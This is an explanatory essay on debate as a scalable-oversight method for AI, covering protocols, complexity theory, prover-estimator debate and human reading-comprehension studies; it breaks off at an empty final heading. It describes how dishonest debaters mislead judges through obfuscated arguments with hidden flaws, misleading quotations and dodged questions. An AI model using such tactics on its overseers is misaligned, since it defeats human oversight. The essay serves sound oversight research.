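# Single-Turn and Multi-Round Debate: What Rebuttal Adds to a Judge's Accuracy

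## Debate before a judge, and what counts as a round

Debate is a proposed method for overseeing AI systems. Two debaters argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less about it than they do, and the judge decides which of them is right. The debaters may be AI models or people standing in for them, and the judge may be a person or a weaker model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check.

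The need for debate comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's answers, and training moves the model toward answers that score well. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, training produces models that sound truthful whether or not they are. The general problem of getting reliable supervision from someone less capable or less informed than the system they supervise is called scalable oversight.

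A second expert is meant to make the judge's job easier by looking for flaws in the first expert's answer, with equal knowledge and a motive to find them. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner, so one debater's win is the other's loss. Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. They also give a formal argument for longer debates.

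Only the training requires a debate. Once trained, the system can simply answer. Many experiments skip the training altogether and stage debates between people, or between models as they come, to see whether a judge gets more answers right. (The word "debate" also covers a different technique, which *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) analyses, where several models revise their answers after reading one another's and a majority vote decides, with no judge.)

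### One statement each, or an exchange

Suppose two debaters have read a short story that the judge has not. In the story, a ship's cook named Maren slips ashore one night and never comes back, and the question is why. One debater argues that Maren had robbed the captain and feared arrest. The other argues, correctly, that Maren went home to a sick brother. Both may quote from the text.

In a single-turn debate, each debater writes one statement without seeing the other's. The debater arguing for the theft quotes Maren as saying, "I took the captain's watch, and nobody thanked me for it." The debater arguing for the brother quotes a letter begging Maren to come home. The judge now has an apparent confession on one side and a motive on the other, and could reasonably decide for the theft, because Maren could have a sick brother and still have stolen the watch.

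In another round, the brother's advocate answers the supposed confession by quoting the sentence before it: "The captain lay in fever, so someone had to stand on the bridge until four." This shows the judge that the watch was a spell of duty, so the brother confessed to nothing, and it gives the judge a reason to doubt the debater who presented the line as a confession. A tool that checks quotations against the text would not have caught this, since every quoted word was in the story.

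The brother's advocate could have dealt with the watch in the opening statement, but only by guessing which of several hundred sentences the opponent would pick and using some of a limited number of words on that guess. If the guess was wrong, the judge would have read a defence against a charge that nobody had made.

The wrong side can reply too, and real replies are messier than Maren's. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, include an exchange about an alien ship carrying off a group of people. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver them to its masters unharmed, and the wrong answer is that it is delivering them to bounty hunters. The advocate of the right answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing writer called this deceptive because it left out the masters'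 ill intent, and quoted lines suggesting that the ship was a trap. Those lines are genuine, but they don't show that the masters are bounty hunters, and a judge who hasn't read the story has to notice that the reply changed the subject.

The second round in Maren's case answered a claim, but it also showed the judge one more sentence of the story. A longer opening statement might have shown the judge that sentence too. So if a judge does better after three rounds than after one, the improvement may come from the replies or just from the extra evidence.

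An experimenter can test whether multi-round debate as a whole helps by comparing judges who read a three-round debate with judges who had no debate. Testing whether the extra rounds contribute anything requires comparing the three-round debate with a one-round debate on the same questions, ideally with the amount of text held equal. A protocol can do better than no debate even if nobody has tested whether its extra rounds help.

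### QuALITY

Many debate experiments use real stories in much the way described above, and they take them from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). This dataset contains 6,737 four-option questions on English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, the free library of out-of-copyright books.

To find out which questions needed more than skimming, Pang and colleagues gave five people 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another 5 seconds to choose an answer. Other people read the whole text without a time limit. The 3,360 questions in the "hard" half of the dataset are those that most of the timed readers got wrong but the untimed readers could answer. The hard questions are answerable. On a sample of them, the majority vote of three new readers with unlimited time matched the accepted answer 89.1% of the time, compared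 with 97.0% for the easy half.

This suits debate research because the experimenter knows the right answer and a debater can find it by reading, but a judge who is short of time or isn't allowed to see the text cannot. Researchers usually keep the right option and one tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses scores 50% on average. General knowledge helps little because the stories are invented. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges started with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer 91% of the time.

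The drawback of this setup is that the judge lacks only some pages. A person supervising a much more capable AI would also lag behind it in reasoning and knowledge, and quotations don't close that gap. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and add tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at the work.

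### Consultancy

Any claim that debate helps requires a baseline. One baseline is the judge answering alone. Another is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer that the judge knows has a 50% chance of being wrong. Consultants get 1,500 characters per round and each debater gets 750, so that the judge reads about as much argument either way.

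Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater hears a persuasive expert who may or may not be honest, and no one contradicts the expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the consultancy judge to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede, because the consultant must defend a false answer half the time, which lowers the judge's accuracy. Open consultancy is a fairer variant, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. Comparing debate with either variant doesn't isolate the effect of extra rounds, since three-round debate could beat three-round consultancy even if rounds two and three did nothing to improve the judge's accuracy.

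### How the protocols differ

Experimenters have to make several design choices before a debate can start, and two studies of "debate" may differ on all of them.

Studies differ in how they set the number of rounds. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed it at three, with at most 150 words per speech, and the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues also used three by default. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. They scored the judge by the logarithm (base 2) of the probability the judge finally placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge at 70% would therefore benefit from another round only if it raised that figure above about 72.5%. This penalty keeps debates short, which matters when the text is hidden from the judge, because each round could expose up to 1.8% of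 an average story and debaters with unlimited rounds could quote all of it. Letting the judge decide when to stop also makes it harder to compare debates by length, because judges will tend to prolong the debates they find hard.

Rounds also differ in the order of speaking. In a simultaneous round, neither debater sees what the other is writing, while in a sequential round the second speaker reads the first speaker's statement before answering. A one-round debate can therefore include a reply if the round is sequential, but only the second speaker can make it, and that speaker also has the last word. With simultaneous rounds, both sides reply, starting in round two. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous opening statements followed by alternating speeches.

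In most of the QuALITY experiments, the researchers assign the answers, so one debater is always arguing for something false. In a proposer-critic debate, one debater produces its own solution and the other assesses it. The critic's instructions vary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree with the proposer, and both can win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) splits a fixed reward between the two. The judge, a weaker model, votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gains from every vote against the proposer, even when the solution is correct.

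When debaters are assigned answers, researchers measure judge accuracy, the share of cases the judge gets right. When the proposer in a proposer-critic debate writes its own solutions and learns from the verdicts, researchers can also measure proposer accuracy, the share of those solutions that are correct. Proposer accuracy may rise while judge accuracy falls.

The purpose of a debater's speech depends on whether the judge can see the source material. When the passage is hidden, speeches give the judge evidence that is not available elsewhere, and experimenters usually mark which quotations are verbatim. Irving and colleagues noted earlier that debate over hidden material works only if debaters cannot falsify the pieces they reveal. When the judge can see the problem and the proposed solution, as in the mathematics and coding tasks, a critic mostly tells the judge where to look.

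### Counting speeches

Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 work on training, label the proposer-critic formats with the letters A for Alice, the proposer, and B for Bob, the critic. In A, the judge reads only Alice's solution. In AB, the judge also reads Bob's critique of it. In ABA, Alice then writes a rebuttal of the critique. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, uses the same three formats in its 2026 experiments but calls them proposal, critique and rebuttal.

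| Format | What the judge reads | Speeches that can answer an opponent | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | One expert, questioned by the judge | 0 | Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues, 2024 |
| Single-turn debate | One argument per side, written independently | 0 | Parrish and colleagues, first study |
| Two-turn debate | One argument per side, then one counter-argument per side | 2 | Parrish and colleagues, second study |
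| Three simultaneous rounds | Three speeches per side | 4 | Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues, 2024 |
| Judge-ended debate | Simultaneous openings, then alternating speeches | Depends on the judge | Michael and colleagues |
| A | Proposal | 0 | Kenton and colleagues, 2026; Arcadia Alignment |
| AB | Proposal, critique | 1 | Kenton and colleagues, 2026; Arcadia Alignment |
| ABA | Proposal, critique, rebuttal | 2 | Kenton and colleagues, 2026; Arcadia Alignment |

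The third column matters most because papers use "turn" and "round" inconsistently. In Irving and colleagues' two-round debate, each agent speaks once, one naming a holiday destination and the other naming a better one. Parrish and colleagues use "turn" for a stage in which both sides write. The 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues uses both words for the same thing, with three "rounds" by default and an experiment that cuts the number of "turns" from three to one. In the 2026 paper, a turn is a single speech, but the step from AB to ABA, which adds one speech, counts as an additional round. Here, a round always means that each debater speaks once, so ABA is a round and a half.

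This causes confusion mainly in the shortest debates. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument from each side, and neither writer had seen the other's. They suggested afterwards that this independence might be a weakness and that debate might need explicit counter-arguments. AB also has one speech from each side, but Bob's speech responds to Alice's. He can therefore take a particular claim and show the judge what is wrong with it, as the second round did in Maren's story.

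Elasky and colleagues have an "openings-only" condition that is easy to misread in the same way. It drops the later rebuttals but keeps the proposer's answer (A) and the critic's verdict on it (B), so it still includes one reply. If judges do as well with AB as with ABA, the second reply added nothing to the first in that setting, but that doesn't show that replies are useless. Testing that in a proposer-critic debate would require removing the critique too, which would leave only the proposer's answer and no opponent.

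## What a reply can do in theory

Irving and colleagues expect replies to help the truthful side because a liar has to make the lie fit everything else the judge might learn, and the opponent needs only one place where it doesn't fit. Their example is a game about a photograph that both debaters can see and the judge cannot. The debaters may say what they like, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat, and marks a small rectangle centred on the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also make the rectangle green at the top or the bottom. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely hard to lie.

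Their one measured experiment used handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. Two programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, while the truthful program won 88.9% of debates in which each side revealed three. The figures for four pixels were 48.2% and 85.2%. A third round added 3.7 points, but it also showed the judge two more pixels, the same problem as with the extra sentence in Maren's story. In these debates the liar had to name a digit in advance and stick to it, and the six-pixel score fell to 74.4% when the liar could change digits along the way.

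### The ladder of complexity classes

In their formal argument, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, then ask which yes-or-no questions the program is certain to get right after a debate of a given length. Computer scientists sort such questions into complexity classes.

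With no debate at all, the judge can answer the questions in P, which are those that a polynomial-time program can solve alone.

If only one side speaks, and only once, the judge can settle the questions in NP, where a "yes" always has a proof that the judge can check. For example, it may be very hard to work out whether 500 exams fit into twelve sessions without any student having two exams at once, but anyone can check a finished timetable. The judge needs no opponent, because a faulty timetable fails the check.

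Single-turn debate corresponds to a less famous class, S2P. *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes it as two lawyers submitting written arguments to a judge without seeing each other's. A question is in S2P if the side that is right always has a statement that wins whatever the other side has written. Even Irving and colleagues' debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice says Alaska and Bob answers with Bali, can work this way. If the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, Bob doesn't need to hear Alice first, because the best destination beats any worse one she might have named.

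If Bob reads Alice's statement before writing his own, the judge can settle the questions in Σ2P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The answer to such a question is "yes" exactly when there is a proposal that no reply can refute. For example, Alice might claim that a long logical formula can be shortened, and offer a shorter one that she says always gives the same result. If she is wrong, Bob can reply with an input on which the two formulas differ, and the judge can check it by evaluating both. If Bob had to write without seeing her formula, he would need one input that exposed every wrong formula she might offer, and in general there isn't one.

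Each further speech moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the holiday debate, Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If the number of speeches can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding who wins from a given position in Go, with a limit on the number of turns, is one such problem.

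In the table, H is the judge's program, q is the question, and x, y and z are speeches. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Debate | The "yes" side can win if | The "no" side can win if | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | H(q) | not H(q) | P |
| One statement by one side | ∃x H(q, x) | ∀x not H(q, x) | NP |
| One statement each, written blind | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | ∃y ∀x not H(q, x, y) | S2P |
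| A proposal, then a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | ∀x ∃y not H(q, x, y) | Σ2P |
| n speeches in turn | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H(q, x, y, z, …) | ∀x ∃y ∀z … not H(q, x, y, z, …) | ΣnP |
| Polynomially many speeches | as above | as above | PSPACE |

S2P and Σ2P differ only in the "no" column. In S2P a single y has to defeat every x, but in Σ2P Bob replies to x, so he can choose a different y for each one.

Most computer scientists believe that the levels differ, but nobody has proved it, or even that PSPACE is larger than P. The Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes, records that if reasonably small circuits could solve every NP problem, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse into S2P. One blind statement from each side would then settle anything that a fixed number of replies could settle, but few people expect such circuits to exist.

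Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. The complexity classes describe which questions a judge can settle with certainty when both debaters play perfectly, so they don't predict what share of questions a particular judge will get right. The judge in the theorem also never makes a mistake in a check it can do. Human judges make such mistakes, and a debater who is good enough at winning may learn to exploit them.

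### Ten halvings of a sum

The benefit of depth is easiest to see in a sum. (Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.) Alice and Bob have the same list of 1,024 numbers. Alice says the sum is 52,310, and Bob says it is 52,300. The judge can look up only one number on the list. The totals alone give the judge no reason to prefer either debater, and looking up a number wouldn't help, because any single entry is compatible with both totals.

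Alice must therefore split the claim. She says that the first 512 numbers add up to 26,140 and the last 512 to 26,170, and the judge checks that these subtotals add up to 52,310. If the full total is wrong, at least one of the subtotals is wrong too. Bob, who has added up both halves, points to the last 512 as wrong. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and so on. After ten splits, the 1,024 numbers are down to one, and Alice has claimed, for example, that number 713 is 61. The judge looks it up and finds 51. If the original total had been right, Alice could have given true subtotals at every step, and the judge would have found that the last number matched her claim.

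Nine halvings would not have helped the judge, because Alice and Bob would still have been arguing over the sum of two numbers, and the judge could have looked up only one of them. An experimenter who compared one round with three on this task would find no benefit and might conclude that extra rounds don't help. But doubling the list adds only one round, and a list of about a million numbers needs only twenty.

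Disputes in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about a large change to a piece of software. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step. The critic picks out one step, a call to a library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can check a version number without understanding the rest of the code.

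Many questions need no narrowing. Suppose the judge wants to know whether the captain in Maren's story recovers from the fever, and the last page describes the captain's funeral. Once a debater quotes that page, the judge can decide. This is like an NP question, where one checkable statement is enough. Further rounds can only repeat the quotation or distract from it. The question about the captain's watch, by contrast, needed one reply. Whether a reading-comprehension question benefits from three rounds depends on how many narrowing steps lie between the debaters' claims and something the judge can check.

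### A listener with room for two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) look for the best rules of debate when the listener can take in only a limited number of arguments.

In their model, five facts bear on a decision. Each favours debater 1 or debater 2, all five count equally, and the right decision is the one that at least three facts favour. The debaters know all five and the listener knows none. A debater can reveal only facts in his own favour and cannot lie, and the listener hears two facts in total. There are 32 possible combinations of facts, and Glazer and Rubinstein count the number in which the listener decides wrongly. (A combination in which the listener is wrong half the time counts as half an error.)

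If one debater presents both facts, the best possible rule produces 4 errors. If each debater presents one fact without knowing what the other has chosen, the minimum is 5. If the second debater chooses after hearing the first, the minimum is 3. So compared with hearing both facts from one debater, adding an opponent makes the listener slightly better off if the opponent can reply and slightly worse off if not.

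The sequential rule works because the listener can learn from what the second debater failed to use. If the facts are numbered from 1 to 5, one of the best rules requires a debater who hears fact 1 from the opponent to answer with fact 2 in order to win. If the answer is fact 2, the chance that debater 1 is right is 20%. If it is fact 3, the chance is 75%, because debater 2 would have used fact 2 if possible. If it is fact 4, debater 1 is certainly right, since facts 2 and 3 must then favour debater 1 as well. Facts 2, 3 and 4 therefore differ in force as replies, even though they carry equal weight. When the debaters choose their facts without hearing each other, the listener can't draw these conclusions, because neither debater is replying to the other.

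Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the same habit in students at Tel Aviv University. They asked 38 of them to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, and an opponent responding that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of them picked Manila, though it is no more relevant than the others. Another 62 students were told that the opponent had cited Amsterdam, and 78% of them picked Brussels.

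The advantage of replying is easily lost, however. The listener has to settle on the rule beforehand, the debaters have to know it, and the best rule is an arbitrary-looking list that nobody would use in conversation. Glazer and Rubinstein also tried a simpler rule, which required a debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. This rule produced 7 errors, compared with 4 when a single speaker had to present two cities from the same group.

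The paper also briefly mentions a format that never fails. Debater 1 claims that three facts favour its side, without proving any of them, and debater 2 wins by showing that one of the three does not. If three facts do favour debater 1, it can list those and debater 2 cannot refute any of them. If fewer do, any list of three contains a false claim. In this format of proposal and critique, the listener has to take in only one proven fact. The reply is worth much more here than in the sequential debate because it refutes a claim instead of just adding a second fact to the first.

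### Flaws that nobody can find

In the dispute about the sum, Bob could always say which half was wrong because he could add. Suppose instead that he had read the correct total in an audited report but could not add up the halves. He would be sure that Alice was wrong but would have to guess which half was wrong at every step. If Alice had put the whole error into one entry, he would reach it in one debate out of 1,024.

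Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters can often create this situation on purpose. They had people debate physics problems that were too hard for the judges. The dishonest side could build a long argument containing a fatal error that the honest side could not find, even though the honest side was certain that the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, someone could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

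A dishonest debater can defend a false answer F by picking a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claiming that A is true and that if A is true, F follows. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but the debaters don't know which. The dishonest debater then defends each claim in the same way, using another statement with even odds of being true. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, one of which is false, and still neither debater knows which.

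Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a huge number that is not prime. A quick test shows the honest debater that the number has factors, without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can't say which claim is false without factoring the number, which is far harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn to distrust it. They worry more about the physics arguments because those look like honest ones. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest critic can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps will almost certainly find no mistake in either the honest argument or the dishonest one.

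The theoretical case for debate is much weaker if the debaters themselves are limited to polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can then trust only conclusions in a class called MA, in which one side writes out a complete proof and the judge checks it with the help of some random choices. MA is a randomized version of NP, near the bottom of the ladder of complexity classes. In the worst case, a long debate between such debaters can establish no more than one of them could by writing out a full proof.

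In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that work within roughly that limit. The honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one who takes exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For the software dispute, this would mean documentation so complete that it already answered any plausible criticism.

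### Prover and estimator

The 2025 protocol restores recursion by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each one is instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. A human judges the last sub-claim. Along the way, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error whenever she has its direction right, and loses when she has it wrong.

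Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and she most likely picks a true one, on which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same a level down, the error shrinks to 0.01. Hiding the flaw no longer helps Alice, because she would now have to find it herself.

Some correct arguments lose under these rules. If a conclusion needs every one of a hundred sub-claims, Bob can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug found that it works, and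 two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the answer changed, which gives ρ = 4. If 50 studies out of 99 were favourable, one error would be enough, and ρ would be 50. The guarantee for an honest estimator doesn't require stability. An honest estimator does well on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover does.

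The original proof contained an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the version revised in July 2026 lists them as co-authors.

The same three, with Brown-Cohen, have since published a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) again lets Bob choose which sub-claim to attack, but he may instead show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which makes her lose at once. If she says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her when most do not, then at least a quarter of the papers she is counting on don't support her. Bob can pick one of those she is counting on at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching the lie. Honesty is the best strategy on each individual question under this protocol, whereas the earlier one guaranteed this only on average.

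But Bob has to be lucky at every level. With ρ = 4 and five levels, a single debate may catch the lie only once in 1,024 tries, so the debaters have to repeat it thousands of times to be reasonably sure of catching it. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of a five-level tree with 99 papers at each branching. Li and colleagues also prove that the work must multiply by ρ with each level for any protocol that can consult human judgment but has no information about how it works. By their measure, debate doesn't help a Bob who can't add to check the sum of 1,024 numbers. Each halving has ρ = 2, and ten halvings multiply to 1,024, so he might as well check every number.

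Depth therefore helps in two cases. In the first, the critic can tell where the flaw is. In the second, the argument has enough independent support that a false conclusion requires many flaws, so a critic who checks part of it at random has a fair chance of finding one.

Models may not learn to play such a game well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train provers and estimators on QuALITY questions, using language models of one to eight billion parameters. The smallest estimator's accuracy wavered around 60% without improving, the provers' rewards stayed near or below zero, and the sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what this kind of training can learn, and they add that their results don't refute the theory. The experiments would be weak evidence against it, because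 the models were small, the debates were shallow, and no test involved hidden flaws.

### How much the judge has to read

Alice and Bob needed ten rounds for their sum because Alice's speeches were short. If she may write at length, one reply is enough. She copies out all 1,024 entries with a running total after each, and Bob names the line that is wrong. The judge reads the entry on that line and the totals before and after it, and compares the entry with the list.

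*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general measure. The Debate Query Complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, in the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly. The transcript can be any length. For a computation of s elementary steps, Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob points to a faulty one. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for that step's result and its two inputs. With 1,024 steps, the judge reads 13 bits. Ten of these are the pointer, which replaces Bob's ten choices between left and right with a single reply.

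For harder questions, Alice and Bob first hold the full, many-round debate that a PSPACE question requires. Alice then writes out the calculation the judge would have used to decide the debate, and Bob points to a mistake in it. This lets the judge settle every question that debate can settle while inspecting a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put this at around 20 bits for an input of length one million. That is the right order of magnitude if the judge's calculation is about as long as the input, but their formula gives about 43 bits for a calculation of a trillion steps.

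They assume debaters of unlimited ability and leave open whether the result holds without that assumption. But if Alice can write out a computation in full, Bob doesn't need unlimited ability, because he can recheck each line in about the time she took to write it. Obfuscation is dangerous when the argument is too long for anyone to write down.

Extra rounds can do two different jobs. They can narrow a dispute, though a single pointed reply does this just as well if the opening statement already shows every step. They can also let a debater respond to a reply, as when Bob brought up the expedited passport, and a longer opening statement can't replace that. A proposer-critic debate about a worked mathematical solution mostly requires narrowing, so the critique is likely to matter a great deal, and the rebuttal is likely to matter mainly when the critic is mistaken or dishonest.

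### One transcript, judged as a whole

Most debate experiments leave out the recursion that the theorems depend on. The debaters produce one linear transcript, and the judge reads all of it and decides who made the better case. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes this as a deliberate choice. Anthropic's researchers didn't use a tree of sub-claims or ask the judge to focus on one decisive point. They expected this to make debate less brittle, and accepted that some questions would take an extreme amount of work to resolve and others would perhaps be impossible.

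In a recursive debate, each round narrows the dispute to a smaller claim, and the last claim decides the whole debate. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater who answers Alaska and switches to Hawaii after the opponent proposes Bali has lost. So has a debater with one refuted point, even if several others still stand. In a three-round linear debate, by contrast, a debater caught quoting out of context in round two can offer a new quotation in round three, and the judge may still prefer that side on balance. The third round gives both sides about 150 more words to say whatever seems most likely to persuade the judge, but it doesn't move the debate into a higher complexity class.

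People don't naturally debate recursively. When Barnes and Christiano let debaters argue more freely, the dishonest ones dodged questions and steered away from their weak points. Barnes and Christiano therefore imposed a structure in which each side states its claims, the other side may object, and one claim with its objection becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the final round wins the debate. Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant, so Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. People can't be copied, so in the human experiments a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

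The Anthropic researchers moved further from the theory because, in their earlier attempts, models often failed to engage with what the opponent had said. For the 2023 experiments, they therefore had each debater write only an opening statement and try to guess the most obvious counter-arguments, which put the debaters in the same position as the two lawyers in S2P.

Parrish and colleagues' finding that replies in a linear debate made no difference to human readers is therefore compatible with everything Irving and colleagues proved, and a finding that replies help would not confirm it. The advice to look at questions with several steps between the claim and the evidence, and at debaters who can find each other's mistakes, still applies to linear debates. Irving and colleagues also propose asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, a test that works for either kind of debate. If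 the judge is still swinging towards whoever spoke last when the debate ends, the debate has not converged.

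## Human readers with limited time: one argument each, then a counter-argument

In 2022 a group at New York University ran two studies of linear debate with human readers. The second added rebuttals to the arguments from the first, so comparing the two helps test whether a reply helps a judge. In both studies, judges could look at the story, but not for long enough to read it.

### One argument each

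For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers through Upwork. Each writer read a whole story or article from QuALITY, then argued for one of two answers to each of several questions about it. An argument could be up to 500 characters long, or roughly 85 words, and came with one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. The researchers didn't tell the writers which answers were correct, but anyone who had read the text would usually know. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge picked a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge picked an incorrect one they had defended, because incorrect answers are harder to defend.

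The wrong answers were tempting. Parrish and colleagues kept a question only if it had a wrong option that at least three of five hurried readers had chosen, or that more than half of those who had read the whole text considered the best distractor. The final dataset has 2,944 arguments on 112 texts.

One question is what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot who is retiring. The correct answer is that Si didn't realise he was a celebrity at the Kudos Room, a fashionable bar. The incorrect answer is his behaviour at the banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending this answer argued that Si cared nothing for symbols of prestige, and quoted a line in which he would have preferred something more tangible than a watch. The opposing writer could have replied that wanting a more useful reward isn't humility, but never saw the argument about the banquet and wrote only about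 the bar.

The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had all passed a reading test. They could read the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. Then they started a timer that gave them 90 seconds with the story, plus 30 more to choose an answer if they ran out. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also had both writers' quotations, and clicking on a quotation took them to the highlighted place in the story. In the third they had the quotations and the arguments. No worker judged the same question in more than one condition.

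Parrish and colleagues break the accuracy figures down by how the incorrect option had qualified.

| Who found the incorrect option tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hurried and unhurried readers (about half the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

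The quotations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 9.8 points. With the arguments added, accuracy was 1.6 to 4.6 points lower than with the quotations alone. Parrish and colleagues interpret this as no clear effect rather than as evidence of harm.

However, the quotations were a product of the debate, since two writers with opposite aims had picked them out. Judges who had both the quotations and the arguments scored 1.0 to 5.2 points higher than judges who had only the story. The debate as a whole seems to have helped slightly, even though the arguments added nothing for judges who already had the quotations. So the paper's title, which says that single-turn debate doesn't help, is a little too strong.

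### What the judges did with the arguments

The typical judge took little extra time to read the arguments. The median time to an answer was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 seconds with the quotations, and 57 seconds with the quotations and arguments. Two full-length arguments contain about 170 words, which would take an ordinary reader about 40 seconds. Many judges must therefore have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story to read them.

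Parrish and colleagues asked workers afterwards how they had approached the task, and 91 replied. Of these, 51 said they had used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading, and 19 gave answers that the researchers couldn't classify. The mistrust was reasonable, since one argument in every pair defended a wrong answer. But workers who ignored the arguments were neither more nor less accurate in that condition than workers who read them. Workers who reported reading the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who didn't.

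Judges were swayed partly by features unrelated to whether an answer was correct. For every ten extra words in an argument, they were 1.2 points more likely to choose the answer it defended. Each extra quotation raised that likelihood by 4.2 points when judges saw arguments and by 2.8 points when they saw only quotations. Arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer than those for incorrect ones, so a preference for length could only add noise to the judges' choices.

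Parrish and colleagues regarded these results as a case study, not as strong evidence against debate. They suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer could answer the other, so the obvious next experiment was to add counter-arguments.

### Adding counter-arguments

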